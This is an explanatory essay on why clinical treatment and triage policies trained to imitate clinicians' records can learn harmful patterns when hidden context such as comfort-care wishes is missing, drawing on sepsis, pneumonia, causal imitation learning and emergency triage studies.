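Among patients who want full treatment, clinicians treat a larger share as lactate rises, from 90% to 97%. A policy trained to imitate those clinicians learns instead that treatment becomes less likely as lactate rises, because sicker patients are more often on comfort care and the policy's inputs don't include patients' wishes.

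A policy that picks the most common action gives a vasopressor to everyone with moderate lactate, including the 40 patients who want only comfort care. At very high lactate, it gives the drug to nobody, so 29 patients whom clinicians would have treated go without it. Its choices match the clinicians' in 54 of 100 cases at moderate lactate and 71 of 100 at very high lactate, so agreement is higher in the group where it withholds the drug from the sickest patients who want full treatment. A policy that samples from the learned probabilities does little better. At very high lactate, it treats about 9 of the 30 patients who want full treatment and about 20 of the 70 who don't.

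More records of the same kind would not help. With a million patients in the same proportions, the clone would learn the same 54% and 29%, only more precisely. Imitation can succeed despite hidden context under some conditions, but a larger sample does not create them.

The error also gets worse when the tool is used at the bedside. A doctor who knows that a patient is on comfort care has no reason to ask the tool about vasopressors, so it will mostly advise on patients who want full treatment. In the invented example, clinicians give vasopressors to 97% of these patients when lactate is very high, but the tool would show 29%. The data behind the AI Clinician also include low blood pressure that clinicians left untreated, so the problem isn't confined to invented tables.

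Offline reinforcement learning can err in the other direction, by greatly overestimating the drug's benefit. Suppose that at very high lactate, 68 of the 70 comfort-care patients die, as do 14 of the 29 patients given the drug, while the one untreated patient who wanted full treatment survives. Then 96% of untreated patients die (68 of 71), compared with 48% of treated ones. An algorithm that learns from survival would estimate that the drug halves mortality, although most of the gap comes from comfort-care patients, whom clinicians were not trying to keep alive. It would still recommend the drug at very high lactate, as clinicians do for patients who want full treatment.

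### A model that treated less as lactate rose

A real model may have shown a reversal like the one in the table. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) uses "toxic mimicry" for a policy that copies harmful patterns from the records, such as withdrawing treatment from patients who should get more. Ren and Liao are due to present the work at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026.

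They trained two models on adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database described earlier. Both recommend fluid and vasopressor doses for each four-hour step, using up to 24 hours of history. The first, MedDT, is a decision transformer, a neural network that reads a patient's stay as a sequence. At each step it receives 44 recorded values, the doses already given, and the total reward the patient went on to collect. Training minimizes the squared difference between its doses and the clinicians'. This is behavior cloning with the outcome as an extra input, although the paper classes MedDT as offline reinforcement learning. The result therefore bears on cloned policies more directly than most of the sepsis literature does.

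The second model, HCT-RL, does not take past doses as input. It learns from both the clinicians' actions and a critic, a network that estimates future reward.

MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its average squared error was 0.0098, against 0.0742, and its value under off-policy evaluation was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. Ren and Liao then tested both with what they call a counterfactual clinical audit, in which they change chosen inputs and check whether the recommended doses move in the direction that guidelines imply.

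For the main test, they replaced every lactate value in a held-out patient's window with one fixed number and changed nothing else. They repeated this at 15 levels, from two standard deviations below average to five above. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so they expected treatment to increase with lactate. Treatment under HCT-RL rose by about 10%. Under MedDT, it fell to about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at the extreme. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT, on a scale where +1 means treatment rises at every step and −1 means it falls at every step.

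Ren and Liao attribute the fall to comfort care. They suggest that very high lactate often coincides with a decision to stop aggressive treatment, and that MedDT learned this association as a rule. The explanation is plausible, and they cite a review in which withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment preceded between 0% and 84% of deaths in intensive care, depending on the study. But they did not identify which patients were on comfort care, so they could not check whether the fall depended on those patients. Several other explanations also fit the same numbers.

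The fall may have been in fluid. The main test combined the fluid and vasopressor doses into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, although the abstract describes the result as a fall in vasopressor dose. A doctor may have good reason to slow fluids in a patient whose lactate has stayed high for a day despite several litres. Another test measured vasopressor alone, comparing a drop in blood pressure by itself with a drop accompanied by rising heart rate and lactate. MedDT responded about equally to both in MIMIC-III, but in the newer MIMIC-IV data it gave less vasopressor when all three worsened. That is closer to the abstract's claim, but heart rate changed along with lactate, so either could be the cause.

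The information MedDT receives about a patient's future could also matter. The test raised the lactate of patients who survived but kept the input indicating that they would do well. Clinicians may have given less treatment to real patients with high lactate and good outcomes because the lactate had a harmless cause, such as a recent seizure. MedDT could have learned to recommend less treatment from those patients, even if comfort care had no influence.

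The altered patients were also unlike real ones. Few people have a lactate five standard deviations above average for 24 hours while their blood pressure, blood acidity and past treatment look normal. Two standard deviations below average, the baseline for the reported percentages, may be lower than any possible lactate value. A network's output for such patients is an extrapolation. The partial recovery in dose at extreme lactate is also some evidence against the comfort-care explanation, under which doses should be lowest there. The lactate result comes from a single training run of each model, the one with the lowest validation error, and Ren and Liao acknowledge that they still need to study how much the result varies between runs.

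Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One would retrain MedDT without patients who had a comfort-care order or, if orders are missing, without data from the last day before each death. The other would retrain it without past doses, changing nothing else, to test whether access to them made the model vulnerable, as Ren and Liao think. Their comparison with HCT-RL cannot establish this because the two models also differ in their training.

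One of those differences might account for much of HCT-RL's success. The part of its training that copies clinicians gives 21 times as much weight to decisions with an active dose as to decisions with none. This weighting would raise the learned probabilities in the invented table from 54% and 29% to 96% and 90%. That almost removes the fall, but only by discounting every decision to withhold the drug, including the right ones. HCT-RL also weights its critic's training towards actions that were rare for a given state. Those weights come from the same records, so they cannot distinguish a comfort-care patient from anyone else with the same measurements.

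The audit is still useful, because it found odd behaviour in a model that had passed the standard tests. However, it checks only the direction in which recommendations change, not how often the policy recommends the drug. If 40% of patients had been on comfort care at both lactate levels in the table, the clone would have learned to recommend the drug at rates of 54% and 58%. It would pass the audit while recommending the drug far less often than clinicians give it to patients who want treatment. Ren and Liao describe the audit as a screen that a policy must pass, and say the policy would still need testing on patients afterwards.

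### What clinicians' orders give away

The record does capture some context through what clinicians order. When a doctor worried about a patient orders a blood test at three in the morning, the time of the order is a sign of that worry, whatever the result.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong such signs are. They studied 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–2006. For 118 of the 174 tests compared (68%), the timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did. For example, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual time.

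Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, went further and removed the results altogether. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The data listed what staff had charged for on the first calendar day, such as two troponin tests (a blood marker of heart damage), a chest X-ray and a dose of aspirin, along with the patient's demographic details and how they came to be admitted. They contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers compared their models with published ones that used full records, including notes, from 216,221 patients. On the ranking scale used earlier, where 50 is chance, the scores were:

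| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 89 | 95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 71 | 77 |
| Long stay | 82 | 86 |

The comparison favored the full-record models. They had 24 hours of data, while a patient who arrived at 11:30 at night contributed only half an hour of charges to the charge-based models. The full-record models were also tuned to their particular hospitals. Since the two sets of models covered different patients, the gap between them is only a rough measure of what physiology adds. Charges also reflect more than clinicians' judgment. A ventilator charge reveals that the patient could not breathe well enough alone, and some charges are for tests that everyone gets. The study shows that a model can score well without using any measurements of the patient's body, but it doesn't show that the full-record models worked the same way.

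Both studies predicted outcomes rather than training a treatment policy, so their relevance to cloning is indirect. It is still fairly strong, because a cloned policy usually learns from the same kinds of record. If its inputs include which tests staff have ordered, it can use them to guess what the doctor already suspects. For patients with chest pain and two troponin orders, it might recommend heart attack treatment and nearly always agree with the doctor. But the recommendation depends on the doctor having thought of a heart attack first. Patients whose heart attacks nobody has suspected have no such orders, and they would benefit most from advice.

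Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a clinician orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result comes back normal. The model still rates the patient as high risk because the clinician ordered the test. If the clinician then orders more tests to find out why, the records start to differ from those the model was trained on.

A missing order can also be informative. In an intensive care unit, low blood pressure with no lactate test for 12 hours may be a sign of comfort care. A clone that learns this pattern could tell many of the patients in the invented table apart, and it would agree with clinicians more often. But when the laboratory is short of staff, the clone might recommend withholding a vasopressor from patients who want full treatment and are still waiting for a test.

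When developers fill in missing values, they can hide the difference between a normal result and one that nobody recorded. In a well-known set of pneumonia records, data collectors entered the same code for both. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found that a model trained on these records predicted a lower risk of death for patients who had not had a common kidney test. They attributed this to doctors seldom ordering the test for patients who look well, which made its absence a proxy for how the patient looked at the bedside.

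### Asthma in the pneumonia records

The same records produced a well-known example of confounding by clinical context. In the 1990s, a Pittsburgh-based project tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, where treatment is cheaper and more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of test patients whom each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

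Caruana and colleagues later reported that one of the methods, which learned readable if-then rules, had produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious added danger in pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Using the rule to decide who could go home would have favoured discharging patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on that intensive care.

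The 46 findings in the records did not include admission to intensive care, so the models could not separate the danger of asthma from the effect of the treatment. In a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek help sooner. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia, which would make asthma look protective because the data covered only patients in hospital. All three explanations can be true, and any of them would make the rule a bad guide to who should go home.

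Testing on held-out patients could not expose the problem. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) applied a rule learner with an adjustable level of caution to the same data. At one setting, it labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 99% of them survived, but all of them had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that applying such results to home treatment assumes that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma is a clear reason to doubt that assumption. Cooper and colleagues called for further validation, preferably in randomized trials.

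The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided they were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method. Logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see this in the model and correct it by changing one number. A neural network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer type of readable model, which again associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

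Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model with these patterns is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer needs to know only how patients will fare under their usual care, not how they would fare without it.

The asthma case, often cited as a warning about learned policies in general, does not apply directly to behavior cloning. A clone trained on where doctors sent pneumonia patients would learn to send those with asthma to intensive care, which is the action that protected them. It would not learn that asthma is harmless, because it is not trained on deaths. The danger is greater for outcome predictors and for any policy built on their predictions. The reverse is true of comfort care, where the clone learns to withhold treatment from patients who want it, while an outcome predictor would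 correctly predict that most patients with very high lactate die. A developer therefore cannot assume that a safeguard against one of these errors will catch the other.

Cloning would still have had trouble with these records. They contain no patients whom doctors sent home, so a clone could not have learned when to admit. If the state had left out asthma, the clone would have averaged patients with asthma together with everyone else, and might have recommended an ordinary ward for people whom doctors had sent to intensive care.

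### Would fuller records supply the context?

Doctors' notes often contain the missing context, such as family meetings, refusals and plans, and a language model can now read them at scale. Adding this context works well for comfort care. If a hospital reliably records patients' goals and developers add them to the state, the clone in the invented example learns to give a vasopressor to none of the comfort-care patients and to 90% and 97% of the others.

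Notes that identify only some of the comfort-care patients help less than one might expect. Suppose they identify 60% of these patients at each lactate level. Among the remaining patients, the clone learns a 71% probability of treating at moderate lactate and 50% at very high lactate. If the notes identify 80%, it learns 79% and 66%. Treating is then the most common action at both levels, which is an improvement, but the probability still falls as patients get sicker. It begins to rise with lactate, as the clinicians' own does, only when the notes identify more than about 95% of comfort-care patients.

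Notes also have the timing problem described in the previous section. A doctor who stops a vasopressor at ten may not write the note until two. If the developer attaches the whole day's notes to the ten o'clock state, the model's input can include the decision it is supposed to predict. Using only what staff had written by ten avoids this, but may leave out a family meeting held at nine. Some context never reaches the notes. A doctor might write "looks unwell", which omits most of what they saw that prompted an early vasopressor. The number of free intensive care beds is usually in another computer system, which developers could link to the patient's record if the hospital had kept the history.

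Large datasets can lack this information too. *Impact of adjuvant chemotherapy delay on overall survival in early-stage breast cancer*, a 2025 study of more than 300,000 patients in an American cancer registry, lists patients' preferences, general fitness and reasons for treatment delays among its missing variables. A registry holds less detail than a hospital record, but these variables would explain why two apparently similar patients received different care.

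More powerful models do not remove the need for such information. *Auditing Black-Box Trends*, a 2026 conference paper on large pretrained models that forecast clinical measurements, argues that standard training rewards them for exploiting confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. According to the paper, this often reverses what the models imply about cause and effect. These models do not choose treatments, but a cloned policy could exploit similar patterns in the reasons for treatment.

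Ren and Liao's results suggest that adding some information to the state could do harm. Unlike HCT-RL, MedDT had access to the doses already given, and Ren and Liao believe it used them to copy patterns of withdrawal. But past doses also provide evidence about context. If someone stopped a patient's vasopressor eight hours ago and nobody restarted it as the pressure fell, that patient is probably on comfort care. Past doses make it easier for a clone to tell such patients from those who want treatment, but may also lead it to recommend continuing to withhold a drug that a clinician stopped by mistake.

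A hospital could ask clinicians to enter each patient's goals of care before the tool shows any advice. This would identify which future patients want full treatment, but developers would still have to find out which past patients in the training records had wanted it.

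## When imitation can work despite hidden context

A policy learned by imitating a doctor can match the doctor's results even if the doctor's choices depend on something unrecorded, as long as that factor doesn't affect how the patient fares. It is difficult to tell which unrecorded factors are harmless.

### A condition on causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the woman with low blood pressure, arrows run from her condition to both the treatment and her survival, and from the treatment to her survival. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses such diagrams to work out when a policy can match an expert's results even though the expert saw more. It assumes that the data do not include the outcome, as in cloning.

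Write X for the action, Y for the outcome and Z for the recorded variables that the policy uses. The check starts by erasing every arrow that leaves X, which removes the treatment's own effect. It then follows each remaining path between X and Y, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open if it can carry an association from one end to the other. Holding a variable fixed closes a path that runs through it as a link in a chain (A → B → C) or as a common cause (A ← B → C). A variable where two arrows meet (A → B ← C) is a collider, and it works the other way round: the path is closed until someone holds the collider, or something it affects, fixed. The condition is that Z closes every path:

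(Y ⊥ X | Z) in the diagram without the arrows out of X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion. When it holds, ordinary cloning with Z as the state, π(x | z) = P(x | z), gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert. Patients with the same z who received different treatments are then comparable, so their recorded outcomes also show what would happen if the policy assigned the treatments. The policy assigns them in the clinicians' proportions, and the total comes out the same:

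Σ P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z), summed over every z and x, equals P(y)

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if no available set Z meets the condition, no policy can guarantee the expert's results in every situation that fits the diagram. The loss might still be small in a particular hospital.

The guarantee is only that results, averaged over all patients, will be as good as the clinicians'. It doesn't cover each individual patient or imply that the policy will do better than the clinicians. It applies to a policy that samples from the learned probabilities, but not to a tool that always shows the most common action.

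### Two diagrams behind the same records

In the first section, clinicians gave fluids to 80 of 100 patients in the same state and a vasopressor to the other 20. Suppose this split came from the rota, because 80 patients arrived when a doctor who prefers fluids was on duty. The hidden variable is then the doctor on duty, and its only arrow goes to the treatment. No open path remains, so the condition holds. If 80% of patients survive with fluids and 90% with a vasopressor, 82 of the 100 survive under the clinicians. A clone that samples treatments in the same proportions also averages 82, while one that always gives fluids averages 80.

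Now suppose that the 20 patients had weak hearts. Heart function affects both the treatment and survival, so the path treatment ← heart function → survival is open, and nothing in the record can close it. The causal diagram for comfort care is the same. If 90% of patients survive with the treatment that suits their heart and 60% with the other, the clinicians save 90 of the 100 patients. The clone that samples its treatments gives 32 patients the wrong one on average and saves about 80. Giving everyone fluids saves 84, which is the best any policy can do without knowing about the heart. The states and actions in the records are identical in the two cases.

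The diagram with the rota is also fragile. The condition fails if the doctor who prefers vasopressors notices deterioration sooner, because the doctor on duty then affects survival directly.

Hidden context that affects the decision and is associated with the outcome can be harmless when the record contains its source. For example, a nurse might telephone a doctor with a low potassium result. The call is unrecorded, but the result is in the state, and including it blocks the path treatment ← call ← potassium → outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a driving example. A driver reacts to car horns that the training data omit, but a clone can still match the driver if its cameras show all the cars whose positions cause the honking. In the paper's constructed example, a clone without the side camera succeeds only half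 the time, while the driver succeeds every time.

When the condition fails, Zhang and colleagues offer another way to match the clinicians' results in some cases. Suppose that treatment and hidden context affect survival only through whether blood pressure recovers, and that researchers can work out from the data how often it would recover under each treatment. Say it would recover in 70% of patients on fluids and 90% on a vasopressor, and it recovered in 85% under the clinicians. A policy that gives a vasopressor to three quarters of patients at random, and fluids to the rest, would reproduce the 85% and therefore the survival rate. If the clinicians had reached 95% by choosing well for each patient, no such mixture would match them. The assumption that survival is affected only through blood pressure is also hard to meet in medicine, because vasopressors can do harm that blood pressure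 does not reveal, such as cutting off blood flow to the fingers or the gut.

### Why a larger state can be worse

Developers often include every available variable in the state. This can break imitation that would otherwise have worked, because one of those variables may be a collider.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with drone recordings of motorway traffic, which they adapted to fit a chosen causal diagram. The data omitted the front car's tail light, which drivers reacted to. A neighbouring car's braking depended on that tail light and on the weather, and the weather also affected the driver's results. A policy that used only the front car's speed produced almost the same distribution of results as the driver. The distance between the two distributions was 0.0018, where 0 means identical. When the policy also used the neighbouring car's braking, the distance rose to 0.2937.

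A test order could do the same in a hospital. In an invented example, a cautious doctor who is on duty half the time orders a lactate test for every patient and gives them all a vasopressor. The other doctor orders no tests and gives everyone fluids. Half of each doctor's patients are badly dehydrated, but this isn't in the record. Nurses order the test themselves when they notice the dehydration, but neither doctor takes it into account. Dehydrated patients survive 90% of the time with fluids and 60% with a vasopressor, while the other patients survive 60% of the time with fluids and 90% with a vasopressor.

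Under the two doctors, 75% of patients survive. A clone that ignores test orders gives each treatment to half the patients, and survival stays at 75%. A clone that uses test orders learns to give fluids to all untested patients and a vasopressor to two thirds of tested patients. But no untested patient is dehydrated and most tested patients are, so each treatment goes more often to patients who do badly on it. Survival falls to 70%, while agreement with the doctors rises from 50% to 67%. A developer who chose the clone's inputs by its accuracy on held-out records would choose the worse policy.

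### Decisions in sequence

Kumor and colleagues extend the condition to sequences of decisions by working backwards from the last action. They find suitable variables for that action, redraw the diagram with the policy instead of the expert choosing it, then check the action before it in the new diagram, and so on back to the first. Each action passes if it meets the condition above in the redrawn diagram, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the policy has taken over the later actions. They prove that imitation can be guaranteed to work in every situation that fits the diagram if and only if every action passes.

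The redrawing matters because a policy's own past actions don't carry the clinical judgment that clinicians' past actions carried in the training records. Suppose half the patients on a ward need a high dose, and the morning doctor can tell which ones by looking at them. The evening doctor continues whatever dose the morning doctor chose, so the morning dose perfectly predicts the evening dose in the records. A policy trained to imitate these doctors does not have the information the morning doctor got by looking, so it picks the morning dose at random. If it then continues that dose in the evening, as it learned to do, half the patients get the wrong dose all day.

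If a laboratory result arrives in the afternoon and separates the two groups, the policy can ignore the morning dose and use the result to get every evening dose right. Patients then do as well as under the doctors, provided the morning dose has no lasting effect. If the result arrives after the evening decision, the policy cannot match the doctors. This refines the worry about MedDT, which took past doses as input. Whether past doses help depends on who will choose the doses when the tool is in use. If clinicians still make every decision, a past dose still means much of what it meant in the training data.

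Kumor and colleagues tested how much the choice of variables matters by generating 10,000 random models for each of several small diagrams. In a diagram where a later action could repair an earlier one, cloning with their chosen variables produced results that differed from the expert's by an average of 0.04%, about the size of sampling error. With every recorded variable, the average difference was 0.26%. Breaking the condition may therefore often do little harm, although in the worst cases they constructed, the clone succeeds half as often as the expert.

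Hospital stays are also much longer than these examples. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports that the sequential adjustment becomes impractical with many steps and variables, and that the existing causal version of behavior cloning accumulates errors from step to step. It proposes two replacements based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the expert's behavior.

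### When the mix of hidden contexts changes

The mix of patients can change while the diagram stays the same. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a hidden context whose frequency differs between the expert's records and the setting where the policy will be used. The context is missing from the records but available to the policy in use, as when a hospital introduces a new bedside test.

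Suppose two kinds of shock, A and B, look alike in old records, and one needs fluids while the other needs a vasopressor. Clinicians could tell them apart and gave 70% of patients fluids. The records then imply that kind A needs fluids if 70% of those patients had it, but a vasopressor if only 30% did. A hospital that does not know the old mix cannot tell which treatment goes with which kind, and a policy that swaps them mistreats every patient. Knowing the mix does not help if it was 50:50, because half the patients would have received fluids either way.

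Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this problem can arise whenever the context does not affect how the patient's state changes and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Two policies can then fit the records equally well even though one is the best possible and the other the worst. They also prove that imitation can work when the context affects how the state changes but not how good a given state and action are. In that case, if the records cover every context that will occur in use, any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal. In a weaker version of this result, the context may move the score of any state and action by up to 0.05 from a common value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss is at most 0.10.

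The positive result does not cover a patient's wish for comfort care, because that wish changes what counts as a good outcome. It might cover differences in how quickly patients respond to a drug, if the recorded state captures everything that matters about how they fare. The result also requires running the policy in its new setting and comparing the resulting frequencies with the records, which in a hospital would mean trying treatments on patients.

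In the simulated care tasks, robots learned to feed, dress, bathe and give drinks to virtual patients who differed in size, preferences and impairments such as tremor. The expert's records omitted these features, and the researchers changed how common they were. The robots learned by reinforcement learning rather than plain cloning, with a reward for success and the expert's records as extra guidance. Larger shifts in how common the features were hurt performance in most of the tasks, especially feeding, drinking and dressing. A correction that reweighted the expert's records could improve performance considerably, and even uncorrected records were better than none.

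The researchers tested imitation without a reward in a simulated recommender system, using 100 expert sequences. The policy did as well as the expert when the mix of users stayed the same. As the mix moved towards its mirror image, the policy's performance fell to catastrophic levels, although it still appeared successful on the imitator's own measure.

### Noisy measurements as stand-ins

Some hidden context leaves traces in the record. Lactate, for example, is a noisy and often delayed sign of how ill a patient is. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, use such proxies to correct a clone. They ask what clinicians would do if a patient's recorded state were set to s and the hidden context kept its usual mix in the whole population:

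P(action a if the state were s) = Σ P(c) × P(a | s, c), summed over every context c

This formula weights contexts by P(c), their mix among all patients, whereas the ordinary clone uses P(c | s), their mix among patients in that state. For the comfort-care table, using P(c) would change the learned treatment rates from 54% and 29% to about 41% and 44%. Treatment would again rise with lactate, but giving no drug would remain the most common action.

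The method needs two kinds of proxy. One is the patient's previous recorded state, which must affect the current decision only through the current state and the hidden context. The other is a noisy measurement that, among patients with the same hidden context, is unrelated to the recorded states before and after it. Both must vary enough with the context to distinguish all its values, and every state must be possible in every context. The hidden context must also be the only unrecorded link between the patient's state and the clinician's decision.

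With two contexts, the calculation amounts to drawing a straight line. Suppose that among patients now in state s whose blood pressure was low an hour ago, 68% have a positive proxy test and 76% were given a vasopressor. Among patients in state s whose pressure was normal an hour ago, the figures are 44% and 48%. Across all patients, 38% test positive. Plotting the vasopressor rate against the positive-test rate and extending the line through the two points to 38% gives a vasopressor rate of 41%. This is the share of patients to whom clinicians would give a vasopressor if everyone were in state s, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how accurate the test is.

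This identifies what clinicians would do, not whether it would help the patient. The corrected policy is also not always better than an ordinary clone. If the two groups in the example are equally large, clinicians gave a vasopressor to 62% of the patients in state s. In an unchanged hospital, an ordinary clone that recommends the drug would agree with them in 62% of cases, compared with 38% for the corrected policy, which recommends against it. The correction helps when the link between the state and the hidden context changes, or when a new device changes the noise in the measurement. It does not protect against a change in the overall mix of contexts, the problem Tennenholtz and colleagues studied.

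Bo and Ghassami tested the method on hourly vital signs and laboratory results from real intensive care patients. The public dataset did not include treatments, so they simulated a clinician who chose one of three levels of support from five vital signs and the previous lactate value. The learner received a noisy version of that lactate. When the researchers changed the noise, a clone that used the noisy value did much worse. On patients with longer stays and higher lactate, the ordinary clones made more errors and varied more, while the corrected policy made fewer errors and stayed stable. The score measured agreement with the simulated clinician, whose rule the researchers wrote, so the test cannot show that real clinicians meet the assumptions. Doctors often respond to trends. They may treat a blood pressure that has dropped from 90 to 66 more urgently than one that has stayed at 66. The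 previous state then affects the decision directly, which violates the requirement on the first proxy.

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) separate context that the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. They use earlier parts of each sequence as instruments, which are variables related to the current state but not to the current noise. Their method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, including robot control. In a hospital, a disturbance that lasted all day could affect both the earlier records and the current decision, making the instruments invalid.

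### What a hospital could check

Records alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because the rota and the weak hearts produced the same 80 and 20 patients. Kumor and colleagues accept this limit, and their method requires the user to supply a diagram.

Records can sometimes prove a diagram wrong. If the rota determines who treats whom, each doctor's patients should be similar in age, blood pressure and lactate on arrival. A clear difference would count against the diagram. Similar figures would be reassuring, but one doctor could still be receiving the patients who looked worst.

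Interviews with clinicians could supply missing parts of the diagram. An interviewer could show a doctor the recorded state from a decision made that day and ask what else the doctor knew, where that knowledge came from, and whether it also affected the patient's outcome. Asking several doctors and nurses about the same case would help, because people often make their decisions sound more orderly than they were. Interviews can reveal an arrow that the developers left out, but clinicians not mentioning an arrow is poor evidence that it is absent.

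A hospital could also have clinicians record their reasons for a few months by choosing from a short list. For example, a clinician who withheld a vasopressor from a patient with low blood pressure could select comfort care, surgery about to start, no intensive care bed, patient refused, or other. Developers could then measure how common each reason is in each state, and whether patients with different reasons have different outcomes after the same treatment. They could also compare a clone trained with the reasons to one trained without them. If the two differ sharply in a state, older records without reasons are a poor guide for that state.

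This would still miss rare contexts. If a particular reason appears in none of 300 decisions, it could still account for up to about 1% of such decisions (the usual 95% limit is 3 divided by 300). Tired clinicians may tick the first box on the list, and having to give a reason may change what they decide. The answers also describe current practice, while most of the training records may come from years when the hospital had different staff, more beds or another policy on comfort care. For those years, developers could link old rotas and bed counts to the records and ask clinicians to review a sample of notes. They could then use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong any remaining hidden factor would have to be to overturn an estimated benefit.

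## Triage policies trained on past triage decisions

Triage records give developers a choice of training target that most treatment records do not. A dose of fluid is simply what the clinician gave, but a triage level is a judgment about how soon a patient needs care, and later events partly reveal whether it was right. A developer can train a model to reproduce the level the nurse assigned, which is cloning in the plain sense. Training on levels that experts set on review is also imitation, but of a different and usually much smaller set of decisions. Training on something that happened to the patient, such as admission to intensive care, produces an outcome predictor, which becomes a triage policy only when somebody decides how much risk gives a patient priority.

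### High agreement, same mistakes

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need urgent care and that nurses recognize 66 of them. A model trained on the nurses' levels then rates the same patients. The numbers are invented:

| | Both rate urgent | Only the nurse does | Only the model does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed urgent care | 66 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Could safely wait | 100 | 50 | 50 | 700 |

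The model agrees with the nurses on 900 of the 1,000 patients (90%), and it sends the same 34 urgent patients to the waiting room as they did. A model that recognized all 34 as urgent and gave the same ratings to the patients who could wait would agree with the nurses on only 86.6%, so a developer who chose between the two models by agreement would pick the worse one.

As with treatments, a clone that always picks the most common action removes nurses' occasional errors but repeats their most common ones for every patient with the same recorded state. If nurses under-triage 30% of patients in a given state, the clone gives all of them the right level, but if nurses under-triage 60%, it under-triages all of them. Whether nurses' levels are a good target therefore depends on how often they are wrong and whether their errors are concentrated in particular states.

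### How often nurses' levels are wrong, and for whom

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives the largest estimate, based on records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Version 5 of the index followed in 2023. Five emergency physicians and three nurses first ranked treatments and events by how critical they were, and a computer rule then compared each assigned level with what happened afterwards. A patient at level 3, for example, counted as under-triaged if they later needed one of the two most critical kinds of intervention, such as a ventilator, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. When pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 charts without seeing the rule's results, the two agreed 96% of the time.

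By this definition, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. The under-triage rate is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. Among patients who needed one of the two most critical kinds of intervention, nurses assigned 65.9% to level 1 or 2 and gave the rest, about a third, a middle or low priority. That third included people in septic shock at level 3 and people with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs at level 4. Some under-triage was less serious, and a stricter definition that left out the less important cases lowered the rate to about 1.1% of visits.

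In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (2025), Sax, Warton and colleagues studied 5,929 patients from the same departments who had one of three emergencies. Nurses gave level 3 to 39% of patients with bleeding around the brain, 30% of those with a tear in the aorta, and 16% of those with a major heart attack. Under-triaged patients with an aortic tear waited about 9 minutes longer for a scan order and stayed 64 minutes longer in the department before transfer or admission. For heart attacks, under-triage made almost no difference to the time before a heart tracing, because triage nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for getting one quickly. The harm from a wrong level therefore depends on the rest of the care pathway. The study did not measure deaths or disability.

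In the 2023 data, nurses under-triaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by White patients. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and several other factors, the risk of under-triage was 18.5% higher for Black patients. It was also higher for men, people from poorer neighborhoods and people taking insulin or a related diabetes drug. Rates of under-triage differed threefold between hospitals.

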